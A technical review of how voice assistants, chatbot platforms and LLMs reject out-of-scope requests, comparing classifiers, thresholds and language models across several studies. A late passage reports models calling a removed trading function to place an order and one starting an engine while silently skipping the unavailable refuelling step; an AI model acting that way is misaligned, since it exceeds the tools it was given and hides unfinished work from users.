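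The watch listens without a wake word, either after the user touches an icon on the display or after it starts a conversation itself, for instance with a reminder to drink. If the intent classifier's confidence is below a threshold, the watch gives a generic fallback reply. The raw log held 7,857 such cases. The researchers removed replies from the middle of a dialogue, empty transcripts and exact duplicates, then labelled the remaining 3,030 utterances by hand.

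| What the rejected utterance was | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Speech or noise not meant for the watch | 2,138 | 70.6% |
| Clear request for something the watch could do | 731 | 24.1% |
| Clear request for something it could not do | 103 | 3.4% |
| Vague request, or several at once | 58 | 1.9% |

The first group included the end of a medicine advertisement, which tells the audience to ask their doctor or pharmacist, and a news report about Trump. Many requests in the second group were open-ended, such as general knowledge questions or requests for a story. Requests for timers and pulse measurements were less common. Sometimes the speech recogniser had changed a decisive word, for example turning "maximale Lautstärke" (maximum volume) into "dezimale Lautstärke" (decimal volume).

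If removing duplicates did not change the proportions, the watch wrongly rejected about 1.6% of everything it picked up (24.1% of 6.5%). The true figure is probably somewhat lower, because the share of unintended speech rose when the researchers ran an automatic classifier over the full log. The labels are also partly guesswork, because the annotators had to infer what users wanted from transcripts alone. Three annotators agreed well on a shared sample, with a kappa of 0.76 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance).

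### Recovering the requests that the watch could have served

Schneider and colleagues then tested a two-stage repair step for rejected utterances. The first stage decides whether the user was talking to the watch. If so, the second stage picks one of 18 skills or labels the request as unsupported or unclear. For each stage, they compared a simple classifier trained on the output of a pretrained encoder (E5 or BGE-M3) with a small language model given written instructions and sometimes a few examples.

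The table gives first-stage results for three classifiers built on E5 and for the better version of each language model. The two error rates are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| Model | Accuracy | Requests to the watch that it missed | Unintended speech that it let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| E5, logistic regression | 90.8% | 10% | 9% |
| E5, support vector machine | 91.3% | 19% | 4% |
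| E5, random forest | 90.9% | 23% | 3% |
| Gemma 4 | 89.1% | 17% | 8% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 87.6% | 25% | 7% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 63.5% | 7% | 49% |

Schneider and colleagues prefer logistic regression because it has the highest F1 score. But they consider reacting to stray speech worse than refusing needlessly, so the support vector machine, which lets through half as much unintended speech, may be the better choice. The two classifiers rank utterances almost equally well (their AUROCs are 0.964 and 0.966), so the difference comes mostly from where their thresholds are set, and adjusting either threshold should give similar results.

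The same is true of part of Qwen's failure. With a few examples in its instructions, its accuracy fell to 45%, well below the 71% it would have got by labelling everything unintended. Its AUROC was still 0.93, so it could tell the two groups apart fairly well, but its default cut-off was in the wrong place.

In the second stage, logistic regression on BGE-M3 chose the right label for 84% of utterances, compared with 75 to 76% for the language models. Giving the language models a short list of five likely intents lowered their accuracy further. The trained classifiers took about 40 milliseconds per utterance, nearly all of it for the encoder, while the language models took 180 milliseconds or more. However, the classifiers had been trained on labelled utterances, roughly 2,400 in each first-stage test and 700 in each second-stage test, and the language models had not been fine-tuned. The result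 supports using a small trained classifier when labelled logs exist, but it doesn't show how larger language models would perform.

### False acceptances that never reach the log

The watch's fallback log contains only rejected utterances, so it can reveal false rejections but not false acceptances. If the classifier confidently mistook a remark from the television for a weather request, the watch read out a forecast and the log did not record the remark.

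A rough calculation shows that the same log is compatible with very different false acceptance rates (FARs). Out-of-scope utterances that the watch correctly rejected made up about 4.8% of all requests (74% of 6.5%). If 0.5% of the requests it accepted were also out of scope, the FAR would be about 9%. If 2% were, the FAR would be 28%.

The blind spot also distorts the mix of rejected utterances. A near-scope request tends to score high for the intent it resembles, so it is more likely than a fragment of background talk to pass the threshold. The 3.4% figure for clear but unsupported requests may therefore understate how often users ask for missing functions.

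The repair step only receives utterances that the main classifier has already rejected, so it can correct false rejections but not false acceptances. It may add false acceptances when it misclassifies stray speech as a request and starts a skill.

False acceptances usually come to light when somebody notices the consequences. In May 2018, a woman near Portland, Oregon, got a call from one of her husband's employees in Seattle, who told her to unplug her Alexa devices. The employee had received recordings of a conversation in her home. Pullen (2018), in *Amazon Explains Why Woman's Amazon Alexa Device Randomly Recorded and Shared Her Conversation*, a report for Fortune, quotes Amazon's account of what happened:

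1. The Echo speaker woke up because a word in the conversation sounded like "Alexa".
2. It took something said next for a request to send a message.
3. Alexa asked aloud, "To whom?", and took more of the conversation for a name in the contact list.
4. Alexa asked whether the name was right, and took yet more of the conversation for "right".

Amazon called the event very rare and promised to look for ways to make it rarer. Amazon is the only source for that account. The German broadcaster DW quotes the law professor Ryan Calo, who found the incident alarming because a private conversation had gone to a third party.

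The four errors in a row were probably not independent. If they had been, with a 5% chance of error at each step, the whole chain would happen about six times in a million. But the same people kept talking at the same distance from the device, and after each question the system favored a particular kind of answer, such as a name from a contact list, which made it more likely to interpret unrelated speech as one. The two spoken questions were meant as safeguards, but nobody in the room seems to have heard them, and the microphone was open to the same conversation that had caused the first error.

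### How much of the traffic should be rejected

To measure both kinds of error, researchers need a sample that includes accepted requests. Men and colleagues at the appliance maker Midea published one from the company's logs. Of its 11,913 utterances, 595 (5.0%) are labeled as ones the assistant should reject. This is close to the estimate above that at least 4.8% of the watch's traffic was out of scope. Both figures are far below the 16% and 25% in the Alexa test sets, but those sets contained only unique utterances, and the studies define "out of scope" differently.

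The 595 utterances are a mixed group.

| Type | Number | Rejected by Midea's best method |
|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable commands, such as an air conditioner at 40 degrees | 232 | 42% |
| Garbled transcripts and meaningless fragments | 154 | 51% |
| Ambiguous chat | 97 | 57% |
| Non-human or synthetic sounds | 53 | 59% |
| Talk between people, or to oneself | 30 | 45% |
| Abusive or illegal language | 29 | 70% |

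Unreasonable commands are the largest type and the one the method catches least often. A text classifier needs information about the device's limits to reject them. It may be easier to pass such a command to the air conditioner's software, which can check whether 40 is a permitted temperature.

With so few utterances to reject, accuracy is a poor measure of performance because a system that accepted everything would score 95.0%. The six general-purpose language models that Men and colleagues tested without fine-tuning all scored lower, between 76% and 90% with the researchers' improved instructions. The next table compares accepting everything with the three fine-tuned systems. Its error rates are approximate because they combine published scores for each type of utterance with the listed number of utterances, and some of the scores don't quite fit those numbers.

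| System | Accuracy | FAR | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 95.0% | 100% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, fine-tuned | 94.3% | 86% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, fine-tuned | 96.4% | 56% | 0.8% |
| Midea's full method | 96.8% | 50% | 0.8% |

Midea's full method adds the household's recent conversations to the small Qwen model's input, along with the three most similar requests from that household that the system had wrongly rejected before. The method is only 1.8 points better than accepting every request, and it still accepts half of the requests it should reject, though Men and colleagues describe the result as a significant advantage.

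That FAR is surprisingly high. Half of the fine-tuning examples were utterances to reject, so the odds of rejection were about 19 times as high in training as in the test data, and we would expect the model to reject too much. Many of the utterances it should reject may be impossible to recognise from their text, or annotators may have drawn the boundary in ways that are hard to learn. A speech synthesiser produced the benchmark's spoken version from the transcripts, so it contains no real household noise.

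### A rejection module that checks the finished interpretation

Alok and colleagues at Amazon built a module that checks the assistant's proposed interpretation of a request, whereas the methods described so far check the utterance itself. For each domain, the assistant produces scored interpretations, each consisting of a domain, an intent and slots. For "what is the time in Boston", the correct interpretation is the time domain, the intent to get the time, and Boston as the city. If the assistant's top interpretation is PlayMusic, the module should block it.

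The module is a small convolutional network that takes the words of the utterance, the parts of the proposed interpretation and the score, and outputs a decision to accept or reject. The researchers first trained the main system on about 10 million utterances directed at a smart speaker. They then ran another 720,000 through it and labelled each top interpretation "accept" if it matched the human annotation and "reject" if it did not. The separate data matter because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its own training examples, so the module would learn too little from them about how the classifier fails. Joint training on a single dataset, as in the Alexa experiment, does not provide examples from outside the classifier's training data.

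Alok and colleagues tested two designs. The first has a module for each domain, which filters that domain's interpretations before they compete with those from other domains. The second has a single module for the whole system, which checks only the overall winner. Each cell gives the percentage of about 100,000 test utterances for which the system acted on a wrong interpretation, followed by the percentage for which it rejected a correct one.

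| Input to the module | One module per domain | One module for the system |
|---|---|---|
| No module | 10.9 / 0 | 10.9 / 0 |
| Score only | 4.9 / 5.0 | 7.1 / 3.1 |
| Score and utterance | 5.5 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 3.2 |
| Score, utterance and interpretation | 4.5 / 2.5 | 4.6 / 2.5 |

Using the score alone amounts to a confidence threshold. In the per-domain design, the module rejected half as many correct interpretations with the full input as with the score alone, and accepted slightly fewer wrong ones, so the other inputs added information that the score did not contain. With the full input, the system-wide module blocked 63 of every 109 wrong interpretations and 25 of every 891 correct ones.

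The two designs ended up equally accurate, since the difference between 4.5% and 4.6% is within sampling error. A single module has to be retrained whenever any domain changes, because the change can alter which interpretation wins. With separate modules, a team can retrain only its own, but somebody has to maintain one for every domain. The per-domain design can also recover when a module wrongly accepts an interpretation, because a better interpretation from another domain can still win.

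The 4.5% is a share of all utterances and includes misunderstood in-scope requests, so it is not comparable with the FARs from the other studies. Alok and colleagues do not report how many test utterances were out of scope. If 5% were, as in Midea's logs, the 4.5% could correspond to almost any FAR from 0 to 90%.

In a second experiment, the system worked from speech recognition output instead of human transcripts. Audio was available for only about 60% of the test set, so the results are not comparable with those in the table. The per-domain modules reduced wrong interpretations from 9.9% to 4.2%, with a false rejection rate (correct interpretations rejected) of 2.3%. Adding information from the speech recogniser lowered these rates to 3.8% and 1.9%. The extra features included the recogniser's word confidence scores, the length of the recording and the number of alternative transcriptions.

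Alok and colleagues found that these features helped the module catch misinterpretations caused by recognition errors, but did not help it ignore harmless errors. In their invented example, the recogniser inserts a stray "he" into "What show do you recommend", and the module rejects the interpretation even though it is still correct. They suggest a confidence measure that gives more weight to the words that matter for the interpretation.

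### One detector for 100,000 chatbots

Qian and colleagues faced much tighter practical limits on IBM's chatbot platform, where they had to serve more than 100,000 customer-specific models. The chatbot designers are mostly not machine learning experts and work by trial and error, so the detector has to train within a minute. At run time, spelling correction, entity recognition, intent classification and out-of-scope detection must together finish within 10 milliseconds. The platform rejects a query when its final confidence is below 0.2, and few designers change that threshold, so one default has to suit everyone.

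Their method keeps the intent classifier and multiplies its confidence by a factor that depends on how familiar the query is. The detector stores a representation of every training example, including any out-of-scope ones. For a new query, it measures the distance d to the nearest stored example, and adds a constant if that example is out of scope. The final confidence is

(1 − f(d)) × classifier confidence

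where f(d) equals d from 0.5 upwards. Below 0.5, f follows an S-shaped curve that keeps the discount small for close matches. Suppose the classifier is 80% confident, and the constant that sets the steepness of the curve is 10. At a distance of 0.2, the discount is about 5% and the final confidence is 0.76. At 0.7 it is 0.24, just enough to pass, and at 0.8 it is 0.16, so the platform rejects the query.

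Qian and colleagues' system multiplies a similarity measure by the classifier's confidence, so high confidence can outweigh some unfamiliarity. An ordinary separate detector instead makes a yes-or-no decision that the classifier cannot overturn. The product resembles the combined score that Bitterwolf and colleagues recommended for images, except that their score uses a learned probability in place of the similarity measure. Qian and colleagues describe their system as modelling intents and out-of-scope queries jointly, but the two parts seem to be combined only in this multiplication.

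The study compared four methods on eight public datasets, including CLINC150 and BANKING77, using the same underlying classifier and detector throughout. For datasets without out-of-scope queries, whole intents making up about a quarter of the training data were relabelled as out of scope. The figures are simple averages over the datasets.

| Method | In-scope accuracy | FAR | FAR at a false rejection rate of 5% |
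|---|---|---|---|
| Discounting | 86.4% | 20.7% | 27.2% |
| Separate yes-or-no detector | 86.9% | 25.8% | 30.3% |
| Confidence threshold | 85.9% | 34.9% | 44.5% |
| Reject class | 90.4% | 35.2% | Not reported |

Discounting beat the separate detector by 3 points in the last column, which is the fairer comparison because both methods reject the same share of supported queries.

The reject class did poorly on kinds of out-of-scope query it had not trained on. The relabelled intents appeared in both training and test data, and on these the reject class had a FAR of 7%, compared with 19% for discounting. Qian and colleagues call the two methods on par for near-scope queries, but by their own figures the reject class was clearly better there. The other out-of-scope queries appeared almost only in the test data, and on these its FAR was 67%, compared with 29% for discounting, even though they were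 further from the supported intents and should have been easier to reject.

In the Alexa study, Kim and Kim drew their training and test examples from the same logs, which favours a reject class. A product team that regularly labels new traffic may be in a similar position, but most designers on IBM's platform are not.

All the methods did much worse on HINT3, a set of three small, unbalanced chatbot datasets intended to resemble real customers' data. Discounting was again the most accurate overall, at 61.5%, but its FAR was 45% and it handled only 69% of in-scope queries correctly.

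Before releasing the method, Qian and colleagues ran it for months on a random 10% of live traffic without showing users the results. For more than 85% of queries, the top confidence score changed by less than 10%. This suggested the update would cause little disruption to existing chatbots, which was reassuring for customers who use the score to decide when to call in a human agent. Nobody labelled the live queries, so the test didn't measure whether the update made the chatbots more accurate.

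### The settings that developers get

Most developers use whatever rejection method their platform provides. Amazon added a fallback intent to its toolkit for Alexa skills in 2018. Jeffress (2018), in *Use the New Fallback Intent to Respond Gracefully to Unexpected Customer Requests*, explains that without it, Alexa may match an unsuitable request to one of the skill's intents and give an unexpected response. The fallback intent lets the skill tell the user what it can do.

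According to Amazon's *標準ビルトインインテント*, the Japanese edition of its list of built-in intents, the fallback intent uses an out-of-domain model that Amazon generates from the skill's intents and sample phrases, so the developer doesn't need to supply out-of-scope examples. Amazon's *Interaction Model Schemas, v0* describes the only control over the model, a sensitivity setting of low, medium or high. A higher setting sends more unsupported utterances to the fallback intent. The default is low, which favours accepting requests, and the documentation gives no error rates for any level.

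Other platforms mostly use a confidence threshold.

| Platform | What happens to a low-scoring request | Default threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogflow CX (Google) | No-match event | 0.3 |
| Lex V2 (Amazon) | Fallback intent | 0.4, according to a user |
| IBM's platform | Out of scope | 0.2 |
| Conversational Language Understanding (Microsoft) | Top intent wins anyway | None |

Confidence scores from different platforms are not comparable, because each platform calculates them differently. On IBM's platform, for instance, the confidences for the intents do not add up to 1. AWS warns in its documentation for an older version of Lex that the *nluIntentConfidence* score is relative and may change as Amazon improves the service. The same threshold could then reject a different share of requests.

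Entering zero does not turn off the threshold in Dialogflow CX, because Google Cloud treats 0.0 as the default of 0.3. The older Dialogflow ES has a similar threshold and, according to Google Cloud's *Default intents*, also lets developers add negative examples to its fallback intent. These are phrases that should not match any other intent, so they work much like out-of-scope training data. On the ES settings page, Google Cloud advises against automatic spelling correction for speech because it cannot repair recognition errors, and notes that corrected text can match the wrong intent.

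AWS's *API runtime Interpretation* describes a threshold at which Lex inserts the fallback intent among its results. A question on Amazon's support forum, *AWS Lex is not recognizing user intent*, gives the threshold as 0.4. The person asking had tested a bot with a long request that mentioned a husband's death and then asked to remove his name from a policy. Lex chose the fallback intent, even though the correct intent scored 0.78. If the report is accurate, something besides the threshold can cause a rejection.

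According to *Intent Confidence Score Threshold*, a third-party guide, Microsoft's service applies no threshold unless the developer sets one, so it returns the highest-scoring intent however low the score. The service's predecessor, LUIS, had a built-in "none" intent for requests that fit no other intent. Rasa can reject requests with a threshold or a reject class, as in the CLINC150 tests, but if the developer sets up neither, it assigns unfamiliar requests to known intents. In *How nlu behave with out of scope sentences ?*, a question on Rasa's forum, a user reports that a model without out-of-scope training assigned "How to make a sandwich" to one of its intents.

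Some platforms can ask the user to confirm a request instead of acting on it or refusing it. Cognigy's *Thresholds* describes separate boundaries for recognising an intent, asking for confirmation, and rejecting it. Confirmation suits a request such as "play Frozen", where a short question is less disruptive than wrongly acting or wrongly refusing. But a spoken confirmation protects users only if they hear it, as the Echo incident showed.

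Lex can also use a more advanced model, though this feature is off by default. AWS's *API NluImprovementSpecification* lists two modes for it. In "Primary" mode, the advanced model handles intent recognition for every request. In "Fallback" mode, Lex uses it only when the standard classifier has low confidence. Like the smartwatch's repair step, Fallback mode misses requests that the standard classifier confidently sends to the wrong intent.

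## Language models compared with trained classifiers

A large language model can route requests without training on the assistant's intents. The developer writes a prompt that contains the list of intents and the user's utterance, and the model replies with one of the labels. To add or remove a function, the developer only has to edit the list. *Beyond the Known* (2024), an early test of ChatGPT on this task, includes a prompt with instructions to return the matching label if the system supports the request and "unknown" if it doesn't.

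A language model can answer "none of these" without having seen out-of-scope examples from the assistant. It also learned its features from a broad range of text, so it can tell chess from music even if no intent required that distinction. But a label name or short description rarely makes clear which requests a function covers, and a transcript missing its decisive word is just as hard to interpret. A plain answer also comes without a score, so the developer can't adjust a threshold to control the false acceptance rate (FAR), which depends on the model and the prompt.

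### Claude Haiku and RoBERTa on the same queries

*When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, by Carson Rodrigues and Oysturn Vas, compares Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, with a RoBERTa classifier that has a reject class. Haiku received the CLINC150 label list but no examples, while the classifier was trained on 15,000 in-scope and 250 out-of-scope queries. The third and fourth rows of the table are calculated from the published recall and F1 scores.

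| | RoBERTa | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| In-scope accuracy | 96.0% | 89.2% |
| False acceptance rate | 41.9% | 14.4% |
| False rejection rate | about 0.2% | about 3.5% |
| In-scope queries sent to the wrong intent | about 3.8% | about 7.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Median response time | 2.4 ms | 981 ms |
| Cost per 1,000 requests | No marginal cost | $0.25 |

The study's most solid result is that Claude, without any training data, matched a fully trained classifier's overall accuracy to within sampling error. The claim that Claude is better at rejection is weaker, because the two systems ran at very different operating points. RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 10 of the 4,500 in-scope queries and Claude about 160. The study therefore doesn't show which system would route more requests correctly at the same FAR.

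RoBERTa rejects too few queries, probably because CLINC150's training data has too few out-of-scope examples. Raising the score of its reject class would correct for this. RoBERTa could reject about 300 in-scope queries that it now routes correctly before its in-scope accuracy fell to Claude's.

At a false rejection rate (FRR) of 5%, Shen and colleagues' ordinary RoBERTa classifier had a false acceptance rate (FAR) of 22% with softmax probabilities and 9.5% with a distance-based detector. Its in-scope accuracy would still have been at least 91.8%. Results from different studies are only roughly comparable, but Claude Haiku seems to do better than a simple softmax threshold and worse than a good distance-based detector.

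Which model takes fewer wrong actions also depends on how many requests are out of scope. Claude sent about twice as many in-scope queries to the wrong intent as RoBERTa did. At the error rates in the table, Claude takes fewer wrong actions than RoBERTa only if more than about 11% of requests are out of scope. In Midea's smart-home logs, 5% of requests were ones the assistant should reject.

Claude did clearly worse on ATIS, a set of air travel questions with 26 intents. It scored 84.1%, compared with 95.9% for RoBERTa and 95.2% for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. Part of the gap comes from compound labels such as "flight+airfare", where Claude often gave a plausible combination that didn't match the official label.

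Other language models may do much worse than Claude on the same task. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) prompted 41 downloadable models with complete label lists, and their mean accuracy on CLINC150 was 46.8%. Some of these models had not been trained to follow instructions, so a well-chosen model would score above the mean.

### New intent lists, noise and delay

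Rodrigues and Vas run a voice platform on which every customer's app has its own set of actions. To simulate a new customer, they split CLINC150's intents into two imaginary apps of 75 each and trained RoBERTa on the first. RoBERTa scored 96.8% on the first app and 0% on the second, while Claude scored 94.3% and 93.9%.

The classifier scored zero because it can't output a label it doesn't have. A more informative comparison is with a method that stores five examples per intent and picks the nearest one, which also needs no retraining. It reached 64.2% on the full CLINC150 test, against Claude's 88.5%. The paper reports no test in which requests for the first app go to a model that has only the second app's list, though the split would have made this a good test of rejection.

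For the noise test, the researchers had a synthetic voice read 120 CLINC150 queries, added white noise and transcribed the result with Whisper, a speech recogniser. With noise as loud as the speech, Whisper got about 29% of the words wrong. Claude's accuracy fell from 98.3% on clean speech to 92.5%, and the word-frequency classifier's fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, leaving a gap of 12.5 points, or 15 queries. The comparison did not include RoBERTa, so it doesn't show that a language model handles noise better than a strong trained classifier.

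Delay is a bigger obstacle than price for a voice assistant. Claude's median response took about 400 times as long as RoBERTa's, and one in 20 of Claude's responses took more than 1.8 seconds. According to the paper, the limit for comfortable conversation is half a second. Claude ran on a remote server and RoBERTa ran locally, so some of the difference between their response times is network time.

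### Broad intents and long lists

Amazon researchers had tested an older generation of models on real chatbot traffic. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (Arora, Jain and Merugu, 2024) compared seven language models from Anthropic and Mistral with SetFit, a small sentence encoder fine-tuned for each dataset. Each prompt described the intents and included the training examples most similar to the query. The three HINT3 datasets and three of Amazon's own had between 8 and 59 intents each.

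The best language models averaged an F1 score of about 0.74, compared with 0.60 for SetFit. All of them were poor at rejecting out-of-scope queries. The average FAR was 36% for Mistral Large, 40% for Claude 3 Haiku and 62% for SetFit. Results varied widely between datasets. Claude 3 Haiku caught 96% of the out-of-scope queries in one of Amazon's sets but only 2 of 56 in another. On a set from an online gaming company, SetFit caught 80%, more than any of the language models.

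A simple change to the training data improved SetFit. The researchers deleted the keywords from training sentences, or replaced them with random letters, and labelled the results out of scope. For example, "looking for a gaming laptop" became "looking for a". This lowered SetFit's average FAR to 51% and raised its F1 score to 0.66.

To find out what makes rejection hard, Arora and colleagues wrote a small dataset of 20 narrow shopping intents. Half were requests for recommendations ("show laptops under 50k") and half were questions about a particular product ("are these laptops under 50k"). They merged up to five narrow intents into a broader one and gave the models between one and five labels at a time. Rejection got worse with broader labels and longer lists, and it declined faster for the language models than for SetFit. Broader labels hardly affected the language models' accuracy on supported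 requests.

The comparison slightly favors SetFit. The study measured rejection by AUROC, which for SetFit used a graded confidence score. The language models gave only a yes or no, so their AUROC is the average of the share of out-of-scope queries rejected and the share of in-scope queries accepted. SetFit's AUROC therefore rewarded good ranking of queries even where a fixed threshold would have failed.

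Five labels is also a very short list. Claude Haiku 4.5 has since rejected 86% of CLINC150's out-of-scope queries with 150 labels in its prompt, so a long list alone is less of an obstacle than it was in 2024. But CLINC150's intents are narrow, so the finding about broad labels may well still apply. If a developer's list includes an intent such as "product questions", the model has to guess which product questions the assistant can answer.

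### Sending only uncertain requests to the language model

If a trained classifier handles the easy requests, the assistant calls the language model only for the hard ones. Arora and colleagues ran SetFit several times on each query, switching off a random tenth of its units each time, and passed the query to a language model when the runs disagreed. With ten runs and Claude 3 Haiku as the language model, the average response time fell from 2.3 seconds to 1.0. The F1 score was 0.696, about halfway between SetFit's 0.658 and Claude's 0.736. The paper's headline result, a score within 2 points of the language model's, excludes the dataset with unfamiliar products.

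Zaera, Popa and colleagues (2025) used a single run in *Efficient Out-of-Scope Detection in Dialogue Systems via Uncertainty-Driven LLM Routing*. They trained their classifier, a compact version of BERT, only on in-scope utterances, and trained a second component to reconstruct the classifier's representations of those utterances. If this component reconstructs a new utterance's representation badly, the system sends the utterance to Llama 3.1 8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model. Llama receives descriptions of the classifier's three most likely intents and either picks one or answers "out of scope".

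The researchers fine-tuned Llama for this without any out-of-scope data. They took five utterances per intent and showed each one twice, once with the classifier's candidates and the right answer, and once with three wrong intents and the answer "out of scope". On 6,492 real utterances from their company, covering 42 intents, fine-tuning lowered Llama's FAR from 60% to 30% when it handled every utterance. About half of its rejections were still wrong.

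The next table shows average F1 on the HINT3 datasets and F1 on the company's data for different amounts of routing.

| Share sent to Llama | HINT3, not fine-tuned | HINT3, fine-tuned | Company data, not fine-tuned | Company data, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.607 | 0.722 | 0.831 | 0.852 |
| Moderate | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.826 | 0.857 |
| High | 0.628 | 0.761 | 0.790 | 0.853 |
| Everything | 0.623 | 0.757 | 0.748 | 0.850 |

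On the company's data, results got worse as an untuned Llama received more of the requests. After fine-tuning, sending it a moderate share of requests worked as well as sending it all of them. The paper gives no response times, so it is unclear how much time this would save.

The gate limits how many out-of-scope utterances the system can reject, because the classifier accepts every utterance that isn't passed to the language model. On one HINT3 dataset, the low setting passed on 70% of the out-of-scope utterances, so the FAR would be at least 30% even with a perfect language model. The high setting passed on 96% and the FAR was 26%, so Llama made most of these errors. *Navigating the Unknown* (Sali and Toraman, 2025) also combines a small classifier for known intents with a language model for detecting the rest.

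Routing utterances to a language model can even undo rejections that the classifier would have got right. In *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations*, Castillo-López, de Chalendar and Semmar (2025) tested this on conversations between several people, including visitors talking to a receptionist robot in a hospital. They trained five BERT models on ten examples per intent. When the five disagreed too much, the system either rejected the utterance or passed it to a language model. In a further version of the system, the language model was given only the intents that BERT ranked most likely, which halved the list of eight.

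The published percentages for the hospital data fit a test set of 133 in-scope and 27 out-of-scope utterances, so the error rates below are based on those counts.

| System | In-scope accuracy | FRR | FAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, rejecting when uncertain | 50% | 47% | 15% |
| DeepSeek-R1 70B (distilled) | 89% | 4% | 74% |
| BERT, passing uncertain cases to DeepSeek | 91% | 2% | 78% |
| The same with a shortened list | 92% | 3% | 67% |
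| Llama 3 70B | 87% | 3% | 96% |

BERT rejected far too many requests to be useful, while the language models rarely answered "out of scope" even though the option was available. With a shortened list of intents, DeepSeek caught 9 of the 27 out-of-scope requests instead of 6. This fits Arora and colleagues' finding about long lists, but the difference is far too small to confirm it. Combining BERT with Llama 3 and a shortened list cut the average response time from 4.0 to 2.2 seconds.

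The second set of conversations came from television series and had 30 intents. People who had seen ten examples per intent classified only 64% of the in-scope lines correctly, and no system got above 42%. Some of the intents overlap so much that a better model would not help.

### Why small language models lost on the smartwatch

On the health watch's rejected utterances, small language models did worse than simple classifiers trained on labelled examples from the same log. The classifiers could learn patterns that no prompt mentioned, such as the difference in length between stray speech, which averaged 48 characters, and clear requests, which averaged 31. They could also learn how the annotators distinguished similar skills, such as news and general knowledge, which the language models tended to confuse.

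The language models were also weak. Schneider and colleagues used versions of Gemma and Qwen with about four billion parameters and turned off step-by-step reasoning to save time.

The models first had to decide whether the speaker was addressing the watch. Understanding the intents helps less with this than with choosing among them, and the transcript omits the speaker's voice, the direction of the speech and who else was in the room. The prompt included an instruction to answer "unintended" when unsure, but Qwen still accepted half of the speech that wasn't meant for the watch, so the instruction was a poor substitute for a threshold.

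### Calling a function that does not fit

Many language models act through tools, which are functions that the developer lists with a name, a description and parameters. The model either replies in text or writes a call to one of these functions. Calling a function that cannot serve the request is also a false acceptance.

The usual test is the irrelevance category of the benchmark that Patil, Mao and colleagues describe in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (2025). Each request comes with a function that cannot fulfil it, and the model should make no call, so a model that never makes a call would get a perfect score. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) reports that the models tested made a call on between 37 and 215 of 240 such requests (15% to 90%).

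In a study that included GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (Zeng, You and colleagues, 2026) found that frontier models made an unsuitable tool call about 20% of the time on average, and open models 37.5%. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), the rate was 8.5% for Qwen3-8B, 21% for Llama 3.1 8B and 54% for Mistral 7B. Llama and Mistral were almost equally accurate when a call was needed, so a model that writes calls well can still make them when it shouldn't. A fourth model appeared to abstain 97.5% of the time only because the scoring program couldn't read the format of its calls.

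These averages hide the difference between far and near requests, as they do for intent classifiers. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know Tool Irrelevance?*, tested five models with up to 14 billion parameters. When they paired requests with random tools, the models made a call at most 0.16% of the time. They then built 5,050 pairs in which the tool was wrong but the request's details fitted the tool's input parameters. In one pair, the user asks whether a Spider-Man game is on sale in the Canadian PlayStation store, but the only tool checks Nintendo Switch games by title and region. The models made a call on 10.5% to 41.9% of these pairs. The rate reached 90% when requests had more matching details.

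To check that the matching details caused the wrong calls, the researchers replaced one parameter with another that the request didn't mention. The tool was still just as unsuitable, but the share of wrong calls fell by 58% for Qwen3-8B and by 83% for Watt-Tool. A matching parameter thus leads to wrong calls in much the same way that a familiar keyword leads an intent classifier to misroute a request.

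Language models can also call functions that are not on the list they have been given. In *Calibration is the Bottleneck* (2026), a user asks a trading assistant to buy shares after the developers have removed the function for placing orders. The model xLAM-2-8b calls the missing function anyway, with all the details correct. When the function is restored a turn later, the model places the order again. Qwen3-8B makes an error that is harder to notice. When a user asks it to fill up a car and start the engine, but it has no function for refuelling, it starts the engine and doesn't mention the fuel. If it has the function but the user hasn't said how much fuel to add, it asks for the amount.

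### Putting a threshold on a language model

A developer can still set an error limit for a language model if there is a score to apply it to. *T-Lens* (Malagnino, Liang and colleagues, 2026) computes such a score from the model's hidden state, the list of numbers the model computes just before it answers. The method finds a direction in the space of hidden states that separates words such as "irrelevant" and "unavailable" from their opposites. It splits this direction into a part that reflects uncertainty and a part that reflects whether the tool applies. It then adds a measure of the model's uncertainty between words as it generated its answer.

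The threshold limits false rejections to 5% of the necessary calls. The figures are averages over 14 versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3 on the Berkeley benchmark.

| Score | Unsuitable calls stopped |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty between words alone | 34.9% |
| Asking the model whether its call is right | 37.2% |
| T-Lens | 52.2% |
| Classifier trained on the hidden state | 56.0% |

The trained classifier in the last row is essentially a rejection head on a language model whose parameters stay fixed. It was trained on labelled calls, while T-Lens needed only necessary calls to set its scale and threshold. Either would be useful, because if Llama 3.1 8B makes an unsuitable call on 21% of irrelevant requests, a gate that stops half of those calls lowers the FAR to about 10%.

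Uncertainty alone was far less reliable on a second benchmark, where the models' confidence was often high. It stopped 15% of unsuitable calls, compared with 55% for T-Lens. On a third benchmark, which involves choosing among many plugins, T-Lens stopped only 17%. Asking the model to check its own call stopped 35% but required an extra query.

Arora and colleagues had already attached a detector to Mistral 7B in 2024. They first made the model choose an intent, with no option to reject the query, then compared its internal representation of the query with those of the training examples for that intent. On the three HINT3 datasets, the FAR fell from 54–80% to 5–29%. In-scope accuracy also fell, from 69% to 41% in the worst case, and each query took about 0.3 seconds longer. A looser threshold would have restored some of that accuracy.

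So a tuned error rate is still useful in a system built on a language model, and a rejection head is too if the developer can read the model's hidden state. Companies that sell access to a model over the internet usually don't expose that state, so their customers have to use a separate detector, a second query or, where available, the probabilities of the answer's words. Schneider and colleagues used such probabilities to score the smartwatch utterances.

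Whichever score a developer uses, they have to set the threshold using requests like those the assistant receives. When Malagnino and colleagues set a threshold using requests written by experts and applied it to requests from real users, T-Lens blocked 18.8% of the necessary calls instead of 5%.
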